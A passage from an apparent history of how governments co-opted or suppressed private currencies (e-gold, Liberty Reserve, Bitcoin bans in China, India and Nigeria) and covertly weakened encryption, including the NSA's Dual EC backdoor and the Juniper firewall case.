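Investigators also obtained 24 warrants to seize more than 58 accounts, though the company could go on redeeming other customers' gold.

The defendants argued that the licensing law did not cover them because they did not deal in cash. According to Aleph Blog's *At the Cato Institute Monetary Policy, Part 2*, Lawrence White, an economist who favours competing currencies, made a similar objection in a talk, saying that gold is not legally "money". In May 2008 the trial judge rejected the defendants' argument, holding that a business can transmit money without handling any cash. Congress had changed the law in 2001, so prosecutors no longer had to prove that an operator knew he needed a licence.

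That July, the companies and Jackson pleaded guilty to the laundering conspiracy and federal licensing offences, and the other two owners pleaded guilty to breaking the District's licensing law. The companies agreed to forfeit $1.75 million. The Department of Justice's *Digital Currency Business E-Gold Pleads Guilty to Money Laundering* (2008) says that e-gold knew criminals were using it, put inexperienced staff in charge of monitoring hundreds of thousands of accounts, and encouraged customers it had caught to move their proceeds to other e-gold accounts. Jackson faced up to twenty years in prison on the laundering charge, but the judge gave him six months of home detention, community service and a $200 fine.

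The plea agreement would have let e-gold stay open. The companies promised to register with the government, verify their customers' identities, report suspicious payments, submit to IRS supervision and hire an auditor to confirm that gold backed every account. The audit requirement suggests that prosecutors weren't trying to protect the dollar from gold, since an audit would make e-gold more trustworthy. But e-gold also needed state licences, which its owners' convictions made very hard to get. The federal offer of co-option ended in suppression when e-gold suspended transfers in 2009.

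### The Liberty Dollar

Most Liberty Dollars were silver pieces that required no new technology, but they are relevant here because their promoter, Bernard von NotHaus, said openly that he wanted to compete with the Federal Reserve. His organisation began producing them in 1998. Each one-ounce piece had a face value of $10, later $20, well above the price of similar silver pieces, according to White's 2014 *Cato Journal* study, *The troubling suppression of competition from alternative monies*. Associates bought the pieces at a discount and spent them at face value. White reports that in 2005 the project's website quoted a Treasury spokeswoman as saying that there was nothing illegal about it.

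In September 2006 the United States Mint (2006) announced that the Justice Department now considered it a crime to use the pieces as money. Section 486 of the federal criminal code, a Civil War law, forbids private metal coins "intended for use as current money", even if their design is original. The Mint objected that the promoters were marketing theirs "to compete with the circulating coinage of the United States". In November 2007 the FBI raided the organisation's head office in Indiana and seized gold, silver and nearly two tons of copper pieces.

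The case also involved some deception. In *United States v. Von Nothaus* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina traced the investigation to June 2004, when a credit union reported that someone had tried to pass a coin that looked like American money. An undercover agent later attended von NotHaus's training seminars. A training video showed him offering somebody a piece and saying, "This is the new $10 silver." A grand jury indicted him in May 2009 for conspiracy, mail fraud, making coins that resembled American ones, and making coins for use as money. Prosecutors dropped the mail fraud charge before the trial. In March 2011 a jury convicted him of the remaining charges after about two hours.

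The prosecutor called the Liberty Dollar a form of "domestic terrorism", according to Reason's *Bernard von NotHaus of Liberty Dollar Has His Motion for Post-Conviction Relief*. In November 2014 the judge upheld the verdict and ruled that Congress may outlaw any private coin meant to circulate as money, even one that doesn't look like official coinage. The Southern Poverty Law Center (2014), which monitors extremist groups, reported that prosecutors had asked for a sentence of 14 to 17 years, but von NotHaus got six months of home detention and probation. The government was also trying to keep more than $6 million worth of his coins.

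### Liberty Reserve

Arthur Budovsky and Vladimir Kats first ran GoldAge, a Brooklyn business that exchanged digital currencies for ordinary money. After police arrested them in 2006, both pleaded guilty to operating without a licence. The Department of Justice's *Liberty Reserve Founder Arthur Budovsky Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* reports that they then moved their new currency, Liberty Reserve, to Costa Rica, and that Budovsky gave up his American citizenship.

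They had arranged the business so that it learned as little as possible about its customers. Customers could not deposit or withdraw money directly. They bought the currency from separate exchangers, many of them unlicensed and in countries with weak supervision, so Liberty Reserve had no bank records identifying its customers. A customer could pay 75 cents to hide his account number from the person he was paying. According to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Liberty Reserve*, an investigator opened an account as "Joe Bogus" of "Completely Made Up City, New York" and used it without difficulty.

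Costa Rica gave them little protection. In May 2013 Spanish police arrested Budovsky as part of an operation involving authorities in 17 countries. The authorities seized five web domains, froze or seized 45 bank accounts and went to court to seize the domains of 35 more exchangers. The charges were conspiracy to launder money and running an unlicensed money transmitting business. The Treasury proposed to stop American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for foreign banks that handled Liberty Reserve's payments, much as it did with Banque Misr's Emirati branches in 2026. Krebs on Security (2013), a news site about computer crime, described the case as part of a wider American effort to pressure virtual currencies.

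Prosecutors alleged that Liberty Reserve had laundered more than $6 billion through 55 million transactions, virtually all of them illegal. In January 2016, Budovsky admitted to laundering a smaller amount, between $250 million and $550 million linked to American accounts, which had handled $1 billion to $1.8 billion in all. Because that figure was negotiated in a plea, it is not a reliable measure of how much was laundered, but it does not support the claim that virtually all the transactions were illegal. He was still plainly running a service for criminals, and the judge sentenced him to twenty years. According to OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, he also had to forfeit $122 million and pay a $500,000 fine.

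### PayPal gets its licences

PayPal's founders began with ambitions somewhat like von NotHaus's. In a memoir, Eric Jackson, an early employee, recalled Peter Thiel telling staff in 1999 that their service would let people escape corrupt governments that inflated away their savings, by moving their money into dollars, pounds or yen.

Like e-gold, PayPal started without all the licences it needed. In February 2002 Louisiana ordered it to stop serving residents until it had a licence, and other states began asking questions. PayPal applied for licences state by state. In 2003 it paid $10 million to settle federal allegations that it had handled the proceeds of illegal gambling, and nobody at the company went to prison.

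PayPal had its own reason to watch its customers. It let them pay by credit card, so it often bore the loss when a thief used a stolen card, and in 2000 it was losing millions of dollars a month. It built software to spot suspicious payments because it would have gone out of business otherwise. E-gold's transfers were final, so the victim bore the loss. PayPal therefore already had much of the surveillance that regulators wanted, while for e-gold it would have been a new expense and driven away some customers.

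Another difference between the two companies complicates the comparison. PayPal's American customers held dollars, so Thiel's idea threatened governments with weak currencies far more than it threatened Washington.

### Competition or concealment

Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, wrote in February 2009 that central control alone had doomed the earlier electronic currencies. Central control did let governments close e-gold and Liberty Reserve by acting against their operators. e-gold's owners were in Florida, and Liberty Reserve, though based in Costa Rica, needed web domains, bank accounts and a founder who sometimes travelled. But DigiCash failed without anyone shutting it down, and PayPal survived with a central operator, since states can license operators as well as arrest them.

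The charges suggest instead that these businesses got into trouble for money laundering and unlicensed money transmission, not for competing with the dollar. That explanation fits Liberty Reserve completely and e-gold fairly well. It does not fit the Liberty Dollar, whose intended use as money was part of the crime. White goes further, arguing that the government has behaved as though it resents any challenge to its near-monopoly on money. If so, the sums at stake were not the reason. Von NotHaus's organisation claimed to have $20 million in circulation in 2006, compared with roughly $780 billion in official notes and coins. Section 486 covers only metal, and the government left alone paper local currencies such as Ithaca Hours, which shops in Ithaca, New York, had accepted since 1991.

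White makes a stronger case about the effect of the rules than about the motive behind them. Rules written for firms that move dollars may keep a company from ever opening to offer gold accounts, even if no official objects to the gold.

The laundering charges also concerned state power. Being able to see payments is part of a state's power over money, and American prosecutors defended that part against e-gold and Liberty Reserve. They were prepared to let a private currency exist if its operator told them who was using it. A currency with no operator would have no one to accept those terms, but its users would still need somewhere to exchange it for dollars, and prosecutors had already targeted exchangers in the Liberty Reserve case.

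## Covert access to encryption, 2000 to 2015

Drawing on documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, Ball, Borger and colleagues report in *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* that the agency began spending billions of dollars on secret ways around encryption in 2000, the year the American government relaxed its export controls on encryption. By then the NSA had already spent thirty years helping to sell foreign governments cipher machines whose messages it could read.

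### Crypto AG

The machines came from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart, the BND, signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970 to run the company together. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which draws on a classified CIA history, reports that the two agencies and the NSA influenced the company's hiring, weakened its ciphers and steered its sales. More than 120 countries bought its equipment, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. At times in the 1980s, Crypto AG's customers accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The CIA and the BND split the company's profits.

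The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto AG and never bought from it. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, who did not know that his machines were rigged. The BND decided the risk of exposure was too great and sold its share to the CIA, which carried on until 2018. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 who owned the company and had used that knowledge to read foreign messages itself, without telling the responsible minister.

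Crypto AG was the most complete form of co-option, because the state owned the supplier. Owning the supplier worked against governments that could not build their own machines or inspect the ones they bought. By 2000, much of the traffic the NSA wanted to read went through software that American companies had built to public standards, and the agency could not buy all of those companies.

### Bullrun

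Bullrun was the NSA's programme for defeating the encryption used in everyday products, and the British agency GCHQ ran a parallel one called Edgehill. NSA (2010), an internal guide to keeping Bullrun secret, lists hacking into computers, intercepting equipment, relationships with companies and advanced mathematics among the programme's methods.

The agency's secret budget had a separate line for the work with companies, called the SIGINT Enabling Project ("SIGINT" is short for signals intelligence). *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), a leaked extract, lists spending of $298.6 million in 2011, a budget of $275.4 million for 2012 and a request for $254.9 million for 2013, or about $829 million over three years. The money was meant to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", influence technical standards and get telephone carriers to cooperate. These sums are probably only part of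 Bullrun's cost, because they do not appear to cover codebreaking computers.

It is hard to tell how much encrypted data the NSA could read. A British memo from 2010 claimed that "vast amounts" of encrypted internet data had become exploitable, but the guide warned that having a capability against a technology did not necessarily mean being able to decrypt it. Also in 2010, GCHQ was decrypting private network traffic for only 30 targets and hoped to add another 300. Snowden said that strong encryption still worked if people set it up properly. Ball and colleagues report that the agencies often went around encryption by stealing keys from companies' servers or taking messages from a computer before it had encrypted them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not deny any of this, and replied that the agencies would not be doing their job if they did not try to counter their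 adversaries' encryption.

### Two points and a secret number

Every encrypted connection begins with numbers that an eavesdropper must not be able to guess. A computer collects a little true randomness and uses a formula, called a pseudorandom number generator, to stretch it into as many numbers as it needs. It sends some of these numbers openly and turns others into secret keys. An eavesdropper who could predict the secret numbers from the open ones could work out the keys and read the traffic without breaking the cipher.

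Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is one of these generators. It uses an elliptic curve, an equation whose solutions are called points. A simple rule for adding two points always gives another point on the curve, so adding nine copies of a point Q gives the point 9Q. This multiplication is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find the multiplier from Q and the result when the numbers are large.

The standard for Dual EC fixed two points, P and Q. Whoever chose them could have picked a secret number, *d*, and made P equal to *d* times Q. A toy version shows what that person could do. It uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with each number replaced by its remainder after division by 17, and Q is the point (5, 1). The multiples of Q repeat every 19, so 27Q is the same point as 8Q. The generator uses only the first coordinate of each point.

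| Multiple of Q | 1 or 18 | 2 or 17 | 3 or 16 | 4 or 15 | 5 or 14 | 6 or 13 | 7 or 12 | 8 or 11 | 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 5 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

Suppose the designer's secret number is 3, so P is 3Q.

1. A user's generator holds the hidden number 9. It computes 9Q and outputs the first coordinate, 7, which the computer sends openly.
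2. To replace its hidden number, the generator computes 9P. Since P is 3Q, this is 27Q, or 8Q, and the new hidden number is 13.
3. It computes 13Q and outputs 16, which the user keeps as a secret key.
4. The designer, listening in, has seen only the 7. He uses the curve's equation to find a point with that first coordinate (either of the two will do) and multiplies it by 3. Three times 9Q is the same as nine times 3Q, which is 9P, so he gets 13, the hidden number. He can now compute the 16 and everything that comes after it.

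The real generator has a 256-bit hidden number and drops 16 bits from each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over the export rules in the 1990s, later helped test the attack on commercial software. The researchers did not know the real *d*, so they substituted points of their own. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that a 16-processor cluster broke a connection made by one version of RSA Security's software in under three seconds and one made by another version in about an hour.

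The design favoured one attacker over everyone else, as the 56-bit key in DES had. But any government with enough computers could break DES, whereas a rival who did not know *d* would have to solve a problem that much of modern encryption relies on.

### How Dual EC became a standard

By 2003 a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had drafted a standard for random-number generators, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005, and NIST adopted the generator in June 2006. By then academics had pointed out that its output was slightly biased, and it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

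John Kelsey, one of NIST's two listed authors, had asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. Q could also have been generated so that nobody knew the private key, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had rejected the idea and "I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

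Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the weakness to an American standards committee in 2005. NIST then added instructions for generating other points, but it advised against using other points, and products that used them could not get federal certification. In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the weakness in public. NIST kept Dual EC anyway, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

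In *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) reported, based on two people familiar with the contract, that the NSA paid RSA Security $10 million and that Dual EC became the default generator in the company's BSAFE software, which other firms built into their products. The payment was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. This is difficult to reconcile with the explanation that Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave in 2014. He said the agency wanted to use Dual EC itself and expected that nobody else would choose something so slow and ugly.

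RSA Security had helped lead the campaign against the Clipper chip. It categorically denied secretly contracting to adopt a random number generator it knew to be flawed, in a statement reproduced by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Several current and former employees told Menn that officials had misled the company about what it was installing.

Nobody outside the NSA has produced *d*, so there is no direct proof that the agency kept it, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. The NSA supplied the points, blocked a safer way of choosing them and paid to have the generator used. According to Ball and colleagues, the agency's internal memos described the effort to get the standard adopted internationally as "a challenge in finesse".

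NIST advised against using Dual EC within days of the news reports in September 2013. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of its revised guidance that April, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence, and finalized the change in 2015.

### Juniper

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and government agencies used to encrypt traffic between their offices. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed what had happened by comparing dozens of versions of the software (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018).

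Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008, with its own Q. The company said that a second generator scrambled the output before anyone outside could see it, which would have defeated the attack. But because of a programming error, the second generator never ran. The same release also lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, the random numbers that the firewalls sent unencrypted, which gave an attacker enough output to recover the hidden number. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another. Whoever knew the *d* for the new Q could read the traffic, and the output still looked random in every test. The researchers confirmed this by putting their own Q into a firewall they had bought and decrypting its connections.

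Juniper told members of Congress that it had added Dual EC "at the request of a customer", according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identifies the customer as the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and made some future contracts conditional on Juniper adding the algorithm. Bloomberg's sources, including an internal Juniper document, attributed the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China objected to being blamed without conclusive evidence, and the American government has never publicly said who was responsible. It is also not publicly known whether the NSA had the key to Juniper's original Q.

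Opponents of government access had long warned that someone might steal the government's keys. The intruder at Juniper exploited the existing weakness without stealing a key, by changing a single constant. American defence agencies were among the customers exposed for three years.

### Going dark or a golden age

While the NSA was working in secret, the FBI publicly told Congress in 2011 that it was "going dark", meaning that it had legal authority to intercept messages but increasingly lacked the technical means. In 2014 its director, James Comey, renewed the complaint, this time with encryption as the main target.

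In 2011, Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton White House on privacy, and Kenesa Ahmad argued that investigators were living in a golden age of surveillance. Mobile phones recorded where people went, message records identified their associates, and companies held databases about almost everyone. Swire and Ahmad asked whether police would rather have the powers of 1990, with readable wiretaps but none of this new data, or those of 2011, with all of the data but some encrypted communications. They thought any agency would choose 2011.

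The federal courts' annual wiretap reports supported them at the time.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption encountered | Could not be read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 |
| 2014 | 3,554 | 25 | 4 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

Justice Department officials replied that the reports omit wiretaps that investigators never bothered to request. The later fall in the total is consistent with that, although investigators may also have found other sources more convenient. Wiretap figures also leave out locked phones. The Manhattan district attorney reported in November 2015 that, in a little over a year, his office had been unable to search about 111 iPhones for which it had warrants.

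Swire and Ahmad disagreed with the FBI partly because they were considering everything the police could learn, while the FBI was concerned with what it could no longer read. Location records can place a suspect at a meeting but can't reveal what he said there. The problem the FBI described in 2015 had hardly begun to appear in the wiretap reports, but by 2025 its forecast about the content of messages had largely come true. That does not refute Swire and Ahmad, because their argument was about the total information available to the police.

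### Encryption by default

The Snowden disclosures helped the forecast come true, though some companies had begun expanding their use of encryption earlier. Google had encrypted Gmail connections by default since 2010, and Apple's iMessage had used end-to-end encryption since 2011. But in October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, where it travelled unencrypted. Google sped up work on encrypting those links, and Yahoo followed in 2014.

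These measures hindered covert collection but had little effect on the police, who could still get data from the company with a court order. Companies then went further and began removing their own means of access. In September 2014, Apple released iPhone software designed so that the company itself could not unlock a customer's phone. That November, WhatsApp began to introduce end-to-end encryption, which covered more than a billion users by April 2016.

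They had commercial reasons to do so. According to a 2020 Reuters investigation reprinted by TechCentral, RSA Security lost credibility and customers, and other American companies lost business abroad. In 2016 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said that by the NSA's estimate the disclosures had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and iMessage suggests that some of the change was coming anyway. Still, the NSA's secret methods had damaged the FBI's open ones, because suspicion of the companies' dealings with intelligence agencies gave the companies a reason to adopt designs that also shut out the police.

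### Accommodation or a change of method

With the 2000 export rule, the US government changed its method of getting access to encrypted messages but did not give up on reading them. The NSA kept looking for companies and standards through which it could do so. For the police, the rule was close to a real concession. They had lost the argument over escrow, and they gained little from the NSA's Bullrun program because the NSA shared decrypted messages with other agencies only if the keys could have come from a legal source.

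The method was not entirely new either, because Crypto AG had been operating throughout the public fight over Clipper. The government gave up open co-option and expanded the covert form. The leaked documents do not prove that officials relaxed the export rules because they had this alternative. Whittaker suspects that commercial data collection gave them a similar reason. But an observer in 2005 who knew only the public record would have wrongly concluded that Washington had stopped trying to control encryption.

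Exposure did not end the practice either. A panel appointed by President Obama recommended that the government never weaken commercial products or standards, but the White House did not publicly adopt the recommendation. Former officials told Reuters that the NSA instead wrote new rules requiring it to weigh the potential damage before seeking a back door and to arrange some kind of warning if an adversary exploits it. The agency told Senate staff in 2018 that it had written a report on the lessons of Juniper, but later said it could not find the report.

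## Bitcoin meets regulators and bans, 2009 to 2021

Prosecutors had charged e-gold's owner, but the Bitcoin network, which Satoshi Nakamoto started in January 2009, had no owner to charge. Its ledger was stored on volunteers' computers around the world, so seizing a few of them would not have stopped the network. About 6,500 of these computers were reachable in March 2015 (Böhme et al., 2015, *Bitcoin*).

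States could still exert control over Bitcoin at several points. Exchanges needed staff and bank accounts, and mining soon moved from home computers to warehouses of specialised machines, whose electricity use is hard to hide. The police could also read the public ledger.

### Licensing the exchanges

The United States began with the exchanges. In March 2013 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the money-laundering rules, explained how they applied to virtual currency. FinCEN (2013) exempted people who obtain coins to buy goods and services. A business that exchanges coins for dollars, or for other coins, is a money transmitter and has to register, keep records and report to the bureau. An "administrator", who issues a currency and can redeem it, is also a money transmitter, but Bitcoin has none. Miners could spend their coins freely but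 became money transmitters if they sold them for dollars. FinCEN relaxed this in 2014 for miners who sell only on their own account. According to CryptoSlate (2026), the guidance was still in force in June 2026, with a supplement from 2019.

In this way Washington co-opted Bitcoin, on much the same terms that prosecutors had offered e-gold. It had little reason to go further, because Bitcoin hardly threatened the dollar. *The Political Economy of Bitcoin* (Hendrickson, Hogan and Luther, 2016) put the value of all bitcoins at about $5.4 billion, or 0.14 percent of the combined value of bitcoins and the US monetary base.

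An exchange could try to avoid the rules by having no headquarters. Binance, the world's largest, long said it had none, but it wanted American customers. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering, licensing and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

Other governments adopted similar rules through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In June 2019 it extended the "travel rule", which banks already followed for wire transfers, to cryptocurrency. If a customer of one exchange sends coins worth $1,000 or more to a customer of another, the first exchange must send the second the sender's name, account or wallet address, and an identifier such as a home address or national identity number.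 It must also send the recipient's name and wallet address. Both exchanges keep the information for the authorities.

The FATF cannot pass laws, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks treat those countries warily. It reported that by June 2025, 99 jurisdictions had passed or were passing travel-rule laws. The rule does not cover payments between people who hold their own keys, because no business handles those payments.

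### Following coins through the ledger

An investigator trying to identify an online drug dealer, for example, could learn much more from the exchanges' customer records by combining them with the ledger. Each sum a Bitcoin owner receives stays separate in his wallet, like a banknote in a purse, and he has to spend the whole sum and send himself the change.

1. She buys drugs for 0.5 bitcoin. The dealer tells her to pay address A, a string of characters derived from one of his public keys.
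2. A week later the ledger shows a payment that uses up the 0.5 at A together with 0.3 at another address, B. Spending both lumps takes both private keys, so she infers that the dealer owns B too. Everything that B ever received is now part of her case.
3. The payment sends 0.7 to address D and, ignoring the fee, 0.1 to address C. Nobody has used C before, and 0.1 looks like change, so she provisionally adds C to the dealer's addresses.
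4. She recognises D as an exchange's address, because colleagues have made deposits there and watched where the coins went. She sends the exchange a subpoena, and it gives her the name, identity document and bank account of the customer who received the 0.7.

Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, demonstrated this kind of tracing in 2013 after making 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and gambling sites to learn which addresses those businesses controlled. The method can go wrong because strangers can agree to combine their coins in a single payment, which makes the inference in step 2 false, and because step 3 is only an educated guess.

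The Silk Road case, which made Bitcoin notorious, shows both the value and the limits of tracing bitcoins. The website opened in February 2011, sold mostly illegal drugs and took only bitcoins. Its sales exceeded $1.2 million a month in 2012, according to an estimate that Hendrickson and colleagues cite. The FBI arrested its operator, Ross Ulbricht, in a San Francisco library in October 2013. Investigators had identified him largely from traces he left elsewhere online, including an old forum post that gave his email address. The ledger mattered more at his trial, where a former FBI agent testified that he had traced about 700,000 bitcoins from Silk Road's servers to wallets on Ulbricht's laptop. Ulbricht received a life sentence in 2015, and Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

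The ledger also helped investigators catch people years later. James Zhong stole about 50,000 bitcoins from Silk Road in 2012, and federal agents found them at his home in Georgia in November 2021.

But arrests did not end the trade. Silk Road 2.0 opened within about a month of Ulbricht's arrest. The police closed it in November 2014, and within hours another site took the name Silk Road 3.0.

### What it would take to ban a currency

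Some governments wanted to stop people from using Bitcoin altogether. Hendrickson, Hogan and Luther asked whether a government could do so simply by refusing to accept Bitcoin.

Each person in their model makes one kind of good, wants some of the others, and holds either one unit of official money, one bitcoin, or nothing. People choose whom to approach by the money they hold, but whether they want what the other person is selling is random. A seller takes a bitcoin only if she expects to be able to spend it. Some people are government agents, who accept official money but always refuse bitcoins, and nobody can identify them in advance. With enough agents, bitcoins become so hard to spend that private sellers refuse them too.

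Hendrickson and Luther (2017), in *Banning bitcoin*, added a penalty for anyone who offers a bitcoin to a government agent. If every private seller would otherwise accept bitcoins, their condition for a successful ban comes down to this:

(1 − *s*) × *g* < *s* × *P* + *k*

Here *s* is the government agents' share of the population, *g* is the average gain from taking a bitcoin to a private seller, and *P* is the penalty. The last term, *k*, is what a seller gives up by accepting a bitcoin, including the cost of holding it and the chance to earn official money instead. Setting *P* to zero gives the condition in the 2016 model.

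Neither paper estimates these quantities for a real country, so the numbers below are only an illustration, with *g* set at 10 and *k* at 4.

| Government agents' share of the population | Penalty above which the ban works |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 5% | 110 |
| 1% | 590 |

In this example, a government with more than 60 percent of the trade needs no penalty, while one with a small share needs a penalty many times larger than anything a user could gain. The ban is easier where everyone trusts the official money, because *k* is then higher. In the 2016 model, it can become impossible if some people who distrust that money refuse it altogether.

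Hendrickson and Luther concede that real police search for offenders instead of meeting them by chance, and that a government may lose supporters if its penalties are very harsh. A more serious limitation is that the models leave out exchanges and investors. They describe a ban on using Bitcoin as everyday money, but most owners hold it hoping its price will rise, or use it to move savings abroad. A government can make Bitcoin useless in shops without affecting either use.

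### China bans the coins

On 14 October 2013 Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, began accepting bitcoins for one of its services. On 5 December the People's Bank of China, the central bank, barred financial institutions and payment companies from dealing in bitcoins, and Baidu stopped accepting them the next day. Individuals could still trade at their own risk, and Chinese exchanges became some of the busiest in the world.

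Some of those customers were evading capital controls. China limits most people to buying $50,000 of foreign currency a year, but a trader could buy bitcoins for yuan at a Chinese exchange and sell them for dollars at a foreign one. *Capital Flight* (2020) identified such trades in the ledger and found that they made up almost a third of the volume on Chinese exchanges.

In September 2017, Chinese authorities forced domestic exchanges to close. In May 2021, they tightened restrictions on banks and payment companies and announced a crackdown on mining. That September, they declared all cryptocurrency business illegal, including foreign exchanges' services to Chinese residents. Beijing cited financial stability and energy conservation, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025).

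Mining gives the best measure of what the ban achieved, because outsiders can estimate each country's share of the network's computing power.

| Date | China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, produced the estimates up to January 2022 from the internet addresses of miners in a few large mining pools, which had about a third of the network's computing power. Rauchs (2021) pointed out in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share had fallen a long way before the ban.

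The figure of zero for China's share is probably wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reasoned that nobody could have built hidden sites for more than a fifth of the world's mining in a month. It considered it more likely that many miners had stayed in China and hidden their location behind foreign proxy servers, then grown confident enough to switch to faster Chinese ones. But a large part of the industry did leave. Between April and August 2021, the American share rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent, according to Rauchs. The network as a whole had almost recovered by December, so China had removed most of the industry from its territory without doing lasting damage to Bitcoin.

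The later estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. It uses a different method, which may explain part of the decline after 2022. China's mining industry could also have grown while its share fell. Cambridge put the country's mining power at about 30 quintillion calculations a second in September 2021, and *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) put it at 115 quintillion. Newer machines account for some of the increase, but this means that miners were still buying equipment. *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* (Spirkovski) reports that Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024.

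Five years after the ban, China was still the third-largest mining country. Philpot reports that enforcement in Xinjiang, a region with cheap power, was still forcing hidden miners out. Chinese people also kept trading through foreign exchanges and private deals. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency for governments and banks, estimated that they received $86.4 billion in coins in the year to June 2023. In February 2026, China's central bank and other agencies restated the ban and extended it to yuan-linked tokens issued abroad without permission.

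### China builds its own

China's leaders objected to money they could not control, but not to the technology behind it. In October 2019, two years after closing the exchanges, President Xi Jinping urged the country to develop blockchains faster. The following year a government research centre, China Mobile, the bank-card company UnionPay and a private firm launched the Blockchain-based Service Network, which rents companies cheap space to run their own ledgers. An operator decides who may take part in these ledgers, which have no anonymous miners or freely traded coins.

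China's central bank began studying a digital currency in 2014 and started public trials of the e-CNY, or digital yuan, in 2020. It issues the currency to large banks, which supply it to customers in exchange for ordinary deposits. With only a phone number, a person can open a wallet that holds up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and spend up to 2,000 yuan at a time. Higher limits require an identity document and a bank account. The central bank calls this "controllable anonymity". A shop does not have to know who its customer is, but the central bank receives a record of the payment and the police can ask who made it.

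The e-CNY strengthens the state's ability to stop a payment, whereas Bitcoin took that ability away. It also lets the central bank see payments that used to pass through the private apps Alipay and WeChat Pay. The public has been less enthusiastic, since those apps already worked well. Between the start of the trials and November 2025, e-CNY payments totaled 16.7 trillion yuan, a small sum compared with what the apps handle. To make the currency more attractive, the central bank had commercial banks start paying interest on e-CNY balances in January 2026.

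China suppressed cryptocurrencies while adopting blockchain technology for its own purposes. It could do both because a shared ledger does not need open membership or a freely traded coin, the features that made Bitcoin hard to control.

### India's court overrules its central bank

Pressure from regulators was also enough at first to curb Bitcoin trading in India. Hendrickson and colleagues report that the country's main trading platform suspended operations two days after the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, warned the public about Bitcoin in December 2013. The trade recovered, and in April 2018 the Reserve Bank gave banks three months to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currency. Owning coins remained legal. Zebpay, one of the largest exchanges, closed its Indian business that September, but other exchanges survived by matching buyers and sellers who then paid each other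 directly.

The exchanges' trade association sued. On 4 March 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the order, holding that the Reserve Bank had the power to protect the banking system in this way but had used it disproportionately. The Reserve Bank had not shown that dealing with exchanges had harmed any bank, and parliament had not banned the coins. The government had a draft law to ban them, with prison terms of up to ten years, but never introduced it.

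India taxed cryptocurrency trading and made exchanges register instead of banning it. Since 2022 it has taken 30 percent of any gain and withheld 1 percent of the value of each sale, which also gives the tax authorities a record of the seller. In 2023 it put exchanges under its money-laundering law, and at the end of that year it moved to block nine foreign exchanges that had not registered. Binance registered in 2024 and paid a fine of about $2.25 million. The 2026 budget kept both taxes and added penalties for failing to report transactions. The Reserve Bank, which still dislikes private coins, has been testing a digital rupee since 2022.

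The court ended the banking ban but did not force the government to give up control. Parliament could have passed a ban that met the court's objection, but ministers chose a system that raises revenue and collects users' names.

### Nigeria loses sight of the trade

On 5 February 2021 the Central Bank of Nigeria ordered banks to find and close the accounts of anyone dealing in cryptocurrency. Nigerians had strong reasons to want cryptocurrency. The naira was losing value, dollars were scarce at the official rate, and during protests against police brutality in 2020 an activist group had turned to bitcoin donations after losing its bank account.

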